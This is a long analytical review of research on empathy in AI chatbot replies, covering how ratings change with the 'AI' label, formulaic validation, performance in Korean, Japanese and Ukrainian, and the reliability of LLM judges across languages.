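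The third study replaced the online writers with trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. When raters weren't told who wrote each reply, GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher than the volunteers'. The gap is limited evidence of how well the volunteers comfort people, because they normally do it by telephone and the study had them write. Only five volunteers took part, and adding more raters makes the average for those five more precise but does little to show how other volunteers would score.

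Later studies also found that AI replies scored higher on empathy than human ones. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared replies to 101 Reddit posts. Replies by people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71 for empathy, while those by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 (*d* = 0.37 to 0.45). They also cite a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), *AI-Generated Empathy*, in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled average of 0.54 standard deviations.

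Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, show how much the result depends on who writes the human replies. Participants always knew whether a reply came from a human or an AI. When undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, participants rated GPT-4o's replies 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. When the researchers instead used Ovsyannikova and colleagues' selected and expert replies, the AI advantage fell to 0.18 points. The second set also included happy experiences, which may explain part of the drop.

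Wenger and colleagues' last study is the most realistic, because 148 people described events from their own lives and most later received a reply to one or two of them. They rated the AI replies 0.26 points higher than the human ones, but the human replies came from strangers, and a friend might have done better. Participants also chose in advance who should answer, and they picked a human 58% of the time (57% to 62% across the four studies), so a high rating for a text doesn't mean that people would rather receive it.

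*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) suggests that the high ratings may have a mundane cause, averaging. When many people guess a cow's weight, the average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses. A model trained on many people's writing may similarly produce a typical comforting message without any one person's clumsiness. This would explain why models beat the average writer by more than they beat a selected one.

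### What the label "AI" changes

Researchers have to keep the text of a reply the same to isolate the effect of labeling it as human or AI. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-generated reply that the researchers labeled as human or AI. People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive. They also rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected its writer had used AI.

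The effect was modest, with a *d* of 0.34 in the first study (725 participants). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study for a university course with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a *d* of 0.47. Zhao's sample had only 272 people after exclusions, so the two results are compatible. The "AI" label lowered ratings slightly in Zhao's study, but both groups still rated the reply above 8 out of 10 on average.

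The label seems to affect some kinds of empathy more than others. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring. Zhao also found a significant difference for sharing feelings and caring, but not for understanding. People apparently accept that a program can understand their problem but doubt that it cares.

One explanation is that people value human empathy because it takes effort. Wenger and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this, since their participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, even though they knew which replies came from an AI. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people also use empathy to judge whether someone is likely to support them in future. A chatbot's sympathy is poor evidence of future support, however much effort seems to have gone into it.

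The label effect is compatible with the high ratings for AI text. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' third study, telling raters the source cut GPT-4's advantage over the crisis-line volunteers from 0.83 to 0.38 points. All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may write better replies, but that wouldn't necessarily change how people react to the label.

### What a high score can miss

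Length doesn't explain why all three models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study got higher ratings than the human writers. The humans averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and more than Llama (147) or Qwen (166). Length could still matter in other studies, since people may take a long message as a sign of effort. In a well-known comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on a Reddit forum, the chatbot's replies were significantly longer, and raters also judged them more empathic.

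Formulaic writing is a better-documented problem. Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled each part of a reply with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice or self-disclosure, and then searched for a sequence of tactics that matched as many replies as possible. The pattern they found starts by restating the problem and telling the person that the feeling makes sense, then alternates between advice or information and further reassurance. In the first study, it matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. In a second study with newer models, it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies but only 6% of popular comments by Reddit users.

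The pattern is looser than these figures imply, because after the opening it allows seven of the ten tactics in almost any order. It leaves out questions, offers of help and self-disclosure. Self-disclosure appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments. The main finding is therefore that models nearly always open in the same way and rarely do those three things. A model has no personal experiences to disclose, but it could ask questions. In the first study, only 1% to 11% of the models' replies contained a question. Most of the models' replies would probably have scored 0 for explorations under EPITOME, though raters found them more empathic than the human replies.

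A rater who sees only one reply can't tell whether the model's replies follow a formula. A user who returns every evening might notice by the third evening that every reply opens with a remark about how hard things must be. Detecting this repetition would require ratings from people who have read many replies by the same model.

Models may also validate feelings when nothing calls for it. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 200 lines of dialogue in English and Japanese and asked whether the next reply should validate the speaker's feelings. Half the lines were labeled as calling for validation. The published error rates imply that Llama 3.1 8B answered yes to about 193 of the 200 lines, and human judges to about 134. GPT-4.1 nano answered yes to about 90 when asked directly but about 180 when told to reason step by step, so the tendency depends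 partly on the prompt.

Validation can also do harm. Suppose a man writes that his sister forgot his birthday and he will never speak to her again. A reply that calls his anger understandable and his decision brave could get full marks for emotional reactions and interpretations. A reply that asks whether she might have been ill could seem dismissive, though it might save the relationship. Desmond Ong, who co-wrote the 2026 review, warns in the Association for Psychological Science's article that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context. None of the instruments above measures whether the person was better off a week later. Training a model to be warmer may also have drawbacks.

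The instruments score advice differently. Perceived Empathy treats practical advice as a form of support, but Lend an Ear counts unsolicited advice as a fault. Adding a sensible suggestion to a reply could therefore raise its score on one and lower it on the other.

### Results from English speakers alone

Of the experiments described here, only Pang and colleagues' tested a language besides English, and about half of their Japanese material was translated. Kumar and colleagues used only English conversations to show that a model can approach experts' reliability. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found the preference for AI replies among English speakers in the United States and Canada. Wenger and colleagues recruited online participants fluent in English and students at an American university, and Gueorguieva and colleagues' posts and replies were in English.

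The models' usual opening may therefore suit English-speaking raters in particular. The rule against unsolicited advice, which comes from English-language guidelines for supportive listening, may do the same. Where relatives show concern by telling each other what to do, a reply that only reflects the person's feelings might seem evasive, but it would score higher under the rule than one that gives advice.

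## Is empathy weaker in other languages or for people of other cultures?

Since 2025, studies in Korean and Japanese have found that several models score lower than they do in English, or choose replies that native speakers would not. Another study kept the language English and changed only how users described themselves, and the scores still changed. The causes of these differences are much less clear.

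### How people seek comfort

*Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) reviews research in which Asians and Asian Americans turned to others under stress less than European Americans did. They were also more likely to use, and benefit from, support that doesn't involve disclosing the problem or their distress. For example, a friend who guesses that something is wrong might suggest a walk and talk about football. Sherman, Kim and Taylor (2009) add that the difference in seeking support holds for academic, social and health problems, and appears in people's behaviour as well as in their own reports. In one of the underlying studies, Taylor, Sherman and colleagues (2004) found that Koreans reported using social support less than European Americans did.

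Heejung Kim explained the pattern in The UCSD Guardian's *Asian Americans Unlikely to Seek Social Support* (2007). She said Asian Americans are more concerned that talking about their troubles will worry others or make them look weak, while European Americans tend to see asking for support as a sensible way to solve a problem.

This matters for tests of empathy because some score a reply higher if it encourages the person to say more. EPITOME gives up to two points for exploring feelings, which may be the last thing wanted by someone who prefers not to discuss them. But Kim's explanation concerns relationships between people. A user's problems don't burden a chatbot, so someone who hides them from friends might share them with it. The findings are also averages for broad groups, and many Koreans do want to talk about their problems.

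### English conversations rebuilt for Korea

*Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim et al., 2025) tested whether models are as empathetic in Korean as in English. The team used GPT-4o to translate conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of short English conversations about emotional situations. Two of the researchers, both native Koreans, sorted the conversations into three groups.

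Some conversations needed only new names, so a trip to Disney World became a trip to Everland, a Korean theme park. Others needed a different reply. In one English conversation, the listener tells someone with a birthday, "I hope you get lots and lots!", meaning gifts. In the Korean version, the listener asks whether they had seaweed soup that morning, a Korean birthday tradition. The researchers dropped conversations that made little sense in Korea, such as one about a neighbourhood shooting and owning a gun. Two people each rewrote half of the rest, checked the other's half, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

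The result, Korean Empathetic Dialogues (KoED), has 1,280 rebuilt conversations, 40 for each of 32 emotions. The researchers wrote another 80 about two emotions that have no direct English equivalent. *Jeong* is a deep bond that grows through shared experience and mutual care. *Han* combines suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing, and Koreans associate it with their country's history.

Five models named the speaker's emotion and then wrote the listener's next reply. Four native Korean speakers aged 25 to 29 gave the Korean replies five scores, each from 1 to 5. For each model, the table shows how often it named a correct emotion (excluding jeong and han) and two of the five reply scores.

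| Model | Emotion named, English | Emotion named, Korean | Emotional reactions, Korean | Cultural appropriateness, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5% | 32.2% | 2.80 | 2.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4% | 33.5% | 2.33 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.7% | 25.7% | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 31.4% | 30.3% | 3.34 | 3.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% | 41.7% | 4.41 | 4.64 |

Every model named emotions less accurately in Korean than in English, with average accuracy falling from 36.8% to 32.7%. The drops for EXAONE and Llama are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers scored both versions against the same labels, which they had often revised to fit the Korean conversations. Those revisions would, if anything, have made the English test harder, so they don't explain the lower scores in Korean.

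The evidence on the replies themselves is weaker. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the four open models lower scores in Korean than in English, especially for cultural appropriateness. The human raters scored only the Korean replies, so no person confirmed that the English ones were better. GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with the raters' (rank correlation 0.649), but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o is equally strict in both languages.

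The models had the most trouble with jeong and han. When the list of possible emotions gave the two words without definitions, the models almost never chose them. Adding Korean dictionary definitions raised recognition to 17.7% for jeong and 13.5% for han. Lee and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't supply deep cultural understanding. But they report no human score, and each of these conversations had only one correct label, so a model that chose "caring" for a scene of jeong got no credit. Adding the 80 conversations and two labels lowered average accuracy by about three points both in Korean and in English translation, so the Korean language can't be the main difficulty.

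### Does EXAONE's Korean training explain its scores?

The South Korean company LG trained EXAONE on a very large collection of Korean text. Lee and colleagues argue that this taught it Korean culture as well as the language. They reason that models of about the same size should have similar language skills, so EXAONE's lead over Llama, Mistral and Qwen in cultural appropriateness must come from something else.

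However, models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they handle Korean. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), Llama 3 doesn't officially support Korean, while LG trained the next version of EXAONE on equal amounts of Korean and English. *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards* (2025) compares the same versions of EXAONE and Llama that Lee and colleagues used. EXAONE scored 45.5 on Korean school exams and Llama scored 32.3, but their scores were almost the same on ScienceQA, a set of science questions in English (39.3 and 38.2). EXAONE's advantage in Korean therefore extends to tasks that don't involve comforting people.

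The scoring rules also mix language with culture. To get full marks for cultural appropriateness, a reply had to reflect Korean customs and be grammatical and natural, so a model that wrote clumsy Korean would lose marks even if it mentioned the seaweed soup. EXAONE also beat the other small models on the other four criteria, which don't mention culture, though by smaller margins. And it was worse than Llama and Mistral at naming the emotions in Korean conversations, which would be surprising if it understood Korean feelings more deeply.

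Claude, which is not Korean-centred, did best on every measure. Lee and colleagues describe EXAONE's score for cultural appropriateness as approaching Claude's, but it is slightly nearer to Llama's. They acknowledge that their design does not separate the effects of language and culture and that the claim about training data rests on a single model, but they conclude that language skill alone can't explain the result.

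EXAONE's lead probably comes from its training data, since a model learns both a language and its speakers' customs from text. But the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. A better comparison would use models that write equally good Korean but learned from different material. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025) tests linguistic competence in Korean, so researchers could use it to match the models. They could also include newer Korean models, such as the one presented in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), which beats EXAONE 4.0 on most Korean text benchmarks.

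### Long replies to close friends

*Too Polite to be Human* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) compared models directly with Korean speakers using a discourse completion task, in which a person reads part of a conversation and decides what to say next. The 12 conversations varied in the speakers' relationship (parent and child, or friends and acquaintances of different closeness) and in whether the news was good or bad.

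Each conversation came with three replies written by humans, averaging about 9, 14 and 25 words, and one written by an AI, averaging 43. Participants could also write their own. In one conversation, a distant acquaintance complains that they still can't introduce themselves in English after six months at a language school. The shortest reply sympathises and suggests keeping at it a little longer. The longest, written by an AI, says the anger is natural, speculates about the school's teaching methods and proposes daily practice.

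Forty Korean speakers in their twenties to sixties took the test, and each model took it 40 times. The speakers preferred longer replies between parents and children, especially when a parent was comforting a child. They preferred short replies between friends, and even shorter ones the closer the friends were. Most models chose the long AI-written option more often than the speakers did, which Park and colleagues call over-empathising.

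The rank correlation between a model's choices and people's was highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.52. It was 0.24 for the Korean model HyperClova, 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for EXAONE, in a newer version than the one in KoED. Extra training in Korean lowered the correlation for three of four open models and barely raised it for the fourth. This is evidence that Korean training data isn't enough to produce Korean manners, although Korean text includes much besides conversations between friends.

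Park and colleagues also conclude that larger models did no better. But their appendix appears to list the download links for the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama under each other's names. If the links are right and the names are wrong, the largest Llama did best and the smallest did worst.

A more serious flaw is that the AI-written reply was always the longest and always the last of the four options. A model may have chosen it because of over-empathising, a bias towards text like its own, or a bias towards the last option. Option order is known to affect models' answers on surveys. The replies that models wrote for the study are better evidence. They averaged 41 words, compared with 7.6 for the human replies.

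Participants who explained why AI replies seem awkward called them "robotic" and mentioned overreaction. Many said the most important skill is *nunchi*, working out from small cues what someone feels and how to respond. Park and colleagues did not run the test in English, so the problem with long replies may not be specifically Korean. An American might also find 43 words too many from a close friend.

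### Validating feelings in English and Japanese

Pang and colleagues' June 2026 study tested emotional validation (telling people that their feelings make sense) in English and Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B validated nearly everything in both languages. Based on the published error rates, it validated about 96 of 100 English lines and 97 of 100 Japanese ones, compared with about 63 and 71 for human judges.

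The researchers also had Llama and GPT-4.1 nano write replies to people who needed validation. Native speakers rated these and human replies without knowing which were which, apparently on a seven-point scale. For emotional understanding, the human replies averaged 5.92, GPT's 5.59 and Llama's 5.35. For how validating the reply felt, the human replies averaged 5.71, GPT's 5.47 and Llama's 5.33.

This reverses the usual finding that people rate AI replies above human ones, but the test was harder for the models because they were small and the human replies had already been classified as validating. The raters agreed only modestly with each other. The published averages combine English and Japanese, so they can't show whether the models were further behind people in Japanese than in English.

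Pang and colleagues used an LLM judge for that comparison. The table shows the judge's average scores for how well the replies acknowledged feelings, with and without three sample conversations in the prompt.

| Model and prompt | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no samples | 5.34 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three samples | 6.05 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, no samples | 5.95 | 5.49 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, three samples | 5.68 | 5.61 |

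Llama's Japanese replies scored far lower than its English ones, and sample conversations did not narrow the gap. GPT's gap was much smaller and nearly vanished with the samples, partly because its English score fell. Llama's weaker Japanese is a more likely reason for most of its gap than a judge that marked all Japanese harshly, which should have lowered GPT's Japanese scores too. Anthropic found Claude warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English, so a lower score outside English is not inevitable.

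The judge could still have penalised some good Japanese replies, because its scoring instructions draw on clinical guidelines that favour naming the person's feelings openly. Pang and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers are often indirect and use *aizuchi*, brief responses that show the listener is paying attention. A Japanese reader might feel understood by a reply that gets a low score under these instructions. The judges in the English-Ukrainian SPLIT benchmark agreed poorly with a native speaker, which is another reason for caution.

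### The same story from a different person

Malik and colleagues' October 2025 study compared English replies to the same English messages, so language can't explain the differences between them. In the emotion-naming test, they gave four models the same 300 accounts from different "personas". A persona combined one of eight cultural regions, one of four genders and one of six age groups. Any of the three could be left out, which makes 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 combinations.

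The user first stated an age group, culture and gender and asked, "Who am I?" The user then described the experience, and the model replied. Software scored each reply on EPITOME's three components. To measure the effect of a label *a*, such as "Confucian culture", the researchers subtracted the score without the label from the score with it and averaged over the stories *s*:

$$\tau(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(s,a) - Y(s,\varnothing)\right]$$

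Here *Y* is the score and ∅ means the user gave no description. If the reply to a story scores 1 for explorations without a label and 0 with one, that story contributes −1. The table shows the average effect of three cultural labels on emotional reactions and explorations.

| Model | English-speaking: reactions | English-speaking: explorations | Protestant Europe: reactions | Protestant Europe: explorations | Confucian: reactions | Confucian: explorations |
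|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +0.13 | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.01 | −0.44 | −0.10 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.51 | −0.56 | −0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.23 |

The Confucian label lowered both scores for every model. A drop of 0.84 is large on a scale with a maximum of 2. The third component, interpretations, hardly changed, so the replies conveyed about as much understanding but showed less curiosity and warmth. Explorations still fell by 0.42 to 0.51 when the label was combined with ages and genders.

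Kim, Sherman and Taylor's review would suggest that fewer questions might suit someone who prefers not to discuss distress. But the label "Protestant Europe" also reduced explorations, which the review gives no reason to expect. The models may have used their replies to address the cultural label instead of asking questions. The words that most distinguished Llama's replies to Confucian personas included "filial" and "piety", and the words that most distinguished its replies to English-speaking personas included "grog". Malik and colleagues conclude that replies to Confucian, African-Islamic and Latin American personas emphasized culture over emotional depth.

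The models also assumed that people from Confucian cultures were less angry. They might label an account "angry" if it came from an English speaker but "upset" if it came from someone from a Confucian culture. Malik and colleagues compared such shifts with an international survey of emotions and found that the models did not consistently match the real differences between cultures.

A persona is a poor substitute for a real user. Few people introduce themselves as members of "Confucian culture", a category from the Inglehart-Welzel map that covers several countries. Real users reveal their background through names, places and habits, if at all, and models often fail to use such hints. The prompt also included an instruction to reply "based on my description and identity", which is close to a request for remarks about culture. Each story stayed the same across personas, which keeps the comparison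 fair but can pair a persona with experiences that don't fit it.

Nobody from the cultures concerned rated the replies. The study shows that a cultural label changed what these models wrote in spring 2025, but not whether Korean or Chinese readers would have felt less understood. It is therefore better evidence that the models stereotype people than that they comfort some people less well than others.

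### Three explanations and how to separate them

A model could score low on empathy in Korean for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. It may write or understand Korean poorly, in which case it needs more training in the language. It may write well but lack cultural knowledge, such as that Koreans eat seaweed soup on birthdays, in which case it needs those facts. Or it may have both the language and the facts but still comfort people as an American would, by naming the feeling, calling it understandable and offering long advice, and more training in either would not change that.

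KoED compares American situations in English with Korean situations in Korean, so it changes the language and the culture together. Separating them requires all four combinations. Suppose native speakers gave a model these invented scores out of 5:

| Situation | In English | In Korean |
|---|---|---|
| American | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Korean | 3.6 | 3.1 |

KoED's design would show only the fall from 4.2 to 3.1. The full table shows that switching to Korean lowers the score by 0.5 points whatever the situation, and that a Korean situation lowers it by 0.6 points in either language. Lee and colleagues could have filled one of the two missing cells by testing the models on the American conversations, which GPT-4o had already translated into Korean as the first step.

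*Nunchi-Bench* (Kim, 2025) tests models with 247 questions about Korean superstitions in both Korean and English, including questions about what advice to give and how to interpret a situation. Because the culture stays Korean, any difference in results between the two versions must come from the language. However, the benchmark has no American questions for comparison, and it tests whether models understand the culture, not how well they comfort someone.

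Even the full table needs human replies in every cell, because Korean raters may be stricter, or the Korean situations may be sadder and harder to answer well. If human replies also scored 0.6 points lower on Korean situations, the model would have no special weakness there.

The 0.5-point drop from switching to Korean could still reflect either poor Korean or American habits. To tell which, a Korean editor could correct the grammar and phrasing of the model's replies without changing their length or content. If the corrected replies scored as well as human ones, the problem was the model's Korean. If they still scored lower, the editor could cut them to the length a Korean friend would use and remove the unrequested advice. If scores then rose, that would suggest American habits were lowering them.

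Missing knowledge is easier to test for. The researchers could add one sentence explaining the seaweed soup to the prompt and see whether the reply improves. The raters should have grown up with the custom and shouldn't know which replies a model wrote or an editor changed.

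## Why is evaluation harder outside English?

A model's reply in Korean or Ukrainian can score badly because the reply is bad or because there was a problem with the test. Many empathy tests are first written in English. To use one in another language, researchers have to translate the prompts and find people or models to mark the replies, and both steps can change the scores.

Suppose a test includes this message: "I left home with my mum in March. She keeps asking when we can go back, and I don't know what to tell her." Someone translating it into Ukrainian has to make the writer a man (*ya vyikhav*) or a woman (*ya vyikhala*), because past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender. An English-speaking reader may imagine a family quarrel, while a reader in Ukraine will probably think of the war. When the model replies, it has to choose between the familiar *ty* and the polite *vy* for "you",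 and the wrong choice can make kind words sound cold or presumptuous. A rater in Kyiv may also expect a different kind of comfort from the reply than a rater in Chicago would.

### The same prompts in English and Ukrainian

Chorna's SPLIT benchmark (July 2026) shows how far marks given by models can differ from a person's. It has 100 prompts on each of five subjects: stress, panic, loneliness, tension and internal displacement (having to flee to another part of one's own country). DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered all 500 prompts in English and Ukrainian. A jury of three models marked all 3,000 replies from 1 to 5 on empathy, natural language and cultural grounding (how well a reply suits the user's background). A Ukrainian speaker with excellent English marked 300 of them on the same scales.

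| Model and scale | Human, English | Human, Ukrainian | Judges, English | Judges, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, empathy | 3.70 | 2.58 | 3.62 | 3.38 |
| Llama, natural language | 3.92 | 2.16 | 3.73 | 3.58 |
| Llama, cultural grounding | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |
| Gemini, empathy | 3.44 | 2.72 | 3.49 | 3.39 |
| Gemini, natural language | 3.56 | 2.70 | 3.56 | 3.84 |
| Gemini, cultural grounding | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
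| DeepSeek, empathy | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| DeepSeek, natural language | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek, cultural grounding | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |

The average human score for Llama's cultural grounding fell from 3.26 in English to 2.16 in Ukrainian, but the judges' average rose from 2.735 to 3.313. A developer who had only the judges' scores would conclude that Llama suited Ukrainians better than English speakers.

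The correlation between the judges' marks and the human's was 0.198 for empathy, 0.149 for natural language and −0.095 for cultural grounding. Each figure pools both languages and all three models, which hides where the judges and the human agreed and where they differed. For the cultural grounding of Ukrainian replies, both ranked the models in the same order, with DeepSeek first and Llama last. They disagreed mainly about the languages. The judges' average for cultural grounding was about 0.80 points below the human's in English and about 0.62 points above it in Ukrainian. Because these gaps almost cancel, the judges look nearly unbiased in SPLIT's overall leniency figure for this scale, which is −0.114. A separate correlation for each language would show whether the judges can tell a good Ukrainian reply from a bad one.

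### Does an English prompt have a culture?

Chorna attributes this to the judges rewarding grammar and structure, while the human rewarded phrasing that a Ukrainian would use. But the judges may not have been wrong about the English replies. If someone writes in English that they have felt lonely since moving, the message doesn't show whether they live in Ireland, Nigeria or Singapore. A judge can reasonably give the reply a low mark for cultural grounding because it contains nothing cultural, and a person can just as reasonably give it a good mark because nothing is missing. A message in Ukrainian gives a clue to the user's background, so the reply has something to adapt to. The judges' marks could therefore have risen because the scale has no clear meaning in English.

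Researchers could check this by adding the same background to both versions, for example that the writer is from Kharkiv. If the judges' marks still rose in Ukrainian, the vagueness of the English prompts could not be the reason.

The scores for natural language are harder to explain away, because it makes sense to ask whether writing sounds natural in both languages. The human rater's average score for Llama fell by 1.76 points, while the judges' average fell by only 0.16. Chorna describes Llama's Ukrainian as overly formal and full of clichés and translated phrases, and if she is right, the judges missed most of the decline in quality.

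The human marks have weaknesses too. They all come from one person, whose first language is Ukrainian. Most people notice awkward phrasing more easily in their first language, so the English replies may have had an advantage. This can't fully explain the lower marks in Ukrainian, though, because DeepSeek's marks did not fall. The scoring guide also mixes the three scales in its description of each mark. A 2, for instance, means that the reply only partly meets the user's emotional need, lacks cultural awareness and sounds slightly robotic. A rater who disliked a reply's clumsy Ukrainian would have had reason to lower all three marks.

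The prompts in SPLIT are another weak point. GPT-4o wrote them and was also one of the three judges. The Ukrainian versions came mainly from machine translation, and a native speaker checked only 75 of the 500. None of the models is current. SPLIT shows that judges and a native speaker can disagree even about whether replies get better or worse in another language, but it is much weaker evidence of how much today's models decline in Ukrainian.

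### What translation changes

Government AI safety institutes have run into similar problems in more languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. By February 2025, they had translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages and used them to test Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The test measured whether the models handle harmful requests safely, not how they comfort people, but it also needed translators, raters and judges.

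The rules required translators to leave proper names unchanged, which put English names into Farsi sentences that run from right to left. The Canadian team responsible for Farsi could not tell how much this affected the replies. The team also used formal Farsi, although people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. This would matter even more in a test of empathy, since few people describe a panic attack in formal language.

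Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily. The two models rarely replied entirely in Cantonese either, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English.

Even an accurate translation can change which answer is right. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The translator wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the team judged the replies by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so the request had become harmless. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* similarly warns that a translated test of medical accuracy may miss the stigma a condition carries in a particular region.

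### Translated tests and local ones

A translated exam still reflects the interests of the people who wrote it. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam in English. Singh and colleagues built a version in 42 languages, Global-MMLU, and found that 28% of the questions they reviewed required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. A model could therefore do well on the Swahili version partly because it answers questions about the United States correctly. Bagheri Nezhad recounts that model rankings could change when only the culturally sensitive questions counted.

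Bagheri Nezhad also describes DaKultur (2025), a study of Danish, which found that automatically translated data were inadequate for testing awareness of Danish culture. Data from native speakers made automatic scoring more useful.

The alternative is to have local people write the test. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asked 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as culture and language, to provoke four models into stereotyping. The experts worked in English and in their regional languages, and the models included Claude 3.5 and SEA-LION, which was built for South-East Asia. An expert from Vietnam can look for a stereotype that no English test contains. But the countries' results are hard to compare, because a higher rate of stereotyping in one country may only mean that its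 experts wrote harder prompts.

Translated prompts make results easier to compare, while locally written prompts are more likely to measure something people there care about. A benchmark can include both if it reports separate scores for them. But locally written prompts don't guarantee broad coverage. A test written in Kyiv, for example, could still miss what a Crimean Tatar would want from a reply. Bagheri Nezhad cites a survey of 105 cultural benchmarks by Wu and colleagues (2025), which found that the benchmarks concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and whole nations.

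### Marking replies in English translation

To avoid needing raters in each language, some researchers translate the replies back into English. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) translated 100 posts from the Reddit part of EPITOME into 30 languages and had 12 models reply. Software translated the replies into English, and three classifiers then marked each of EPITOME's three components as present or absent.

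The score is the share of replies in which all three marks match those of the model's English reply to the same post. If the English reply has an emotional reaction and an interpretation but the Japanese reply has only an emotional reaction, the pair is a mismatch. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on average, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.45. GPT-4o scored 0.86 for languages written in the Latin script and 0.77 for languages written in Indic scripts, such as Hindi.

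Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes by the classifiers, which were right 87%, 96% and 87% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two replies with exactly the same components would match only about 56% of the time. GPT-4o's replies matched much more often than that, so the classifiers evidently repeat many of their mistakes on similar texts. To interpret the scores, one would need to know how often two English replies to the same post match.

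Translation into English also removes some of what the test should measure. The informal *ty* and the formal *vy* both become "you", so a reply that is far too familiar can look identical to a properly respectful one. Native speakers of ten languages rated how well the translation software preserved information, giving it an average of 4.26 out of 5. Gupta and colleagues did not check whether it also preserved empathy, because that requires people with clinical expertise in each language.

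The score also treats English as the standard. A Japanese reply with fewer questions counts as inconsistent, though a Japanese reader might prefer it.

### How well do LLM judges work in other languages?

A judge that reads the original reply avoids the losses of translation, but it has to understand the language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave judges the same questions and answers in different languages. A reliable judge should give the same verdict in every language. Across 25 languages, agreement averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. Consistency was particularly poor in languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training improved it. The study tests reliability but not validity, since a judge that made the same mistake in every language would score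 perfectly.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed how researchers check the language models they use as judges outside English. It covers 33 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, up to November 2025. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or an answer key in at least one language, but often not in every language the judge was meant for. One paper, for example, built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers did not check the judge, and three of those judged text in languages with little training data, including Nepali and Yoruba.

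The review also cites two findings that fit SPLIT's results. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when people disagreed, especially in languages with less data or a non-Latin script. Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed less with people on replies that involved cultural details.

Other results look better. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels for a sample of 3,000 replies in South Asian languages with those of 18 bilingual annotators, and kappa averaged 0.63 across languages. Sorting replies into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous is probably easier than deciding whether a reply suits a culture. The annotators also worked from guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's own instructions, which would have helped them agree with it.

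A judge can miss half of the unacceptable replies even when its kappa is above 0.6, as the Japanese results of the institutes' joint test show. Human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 replies unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of those. It still agreed with the annotators on 90% of all replies, and kappa works out at 0.62. For the other model, the judge missed 19 of 30 unacceptable replies, although overall agreement was 95%. When most replies are acceptable, a judge can agree with people most of the time just by passing nearly everything.

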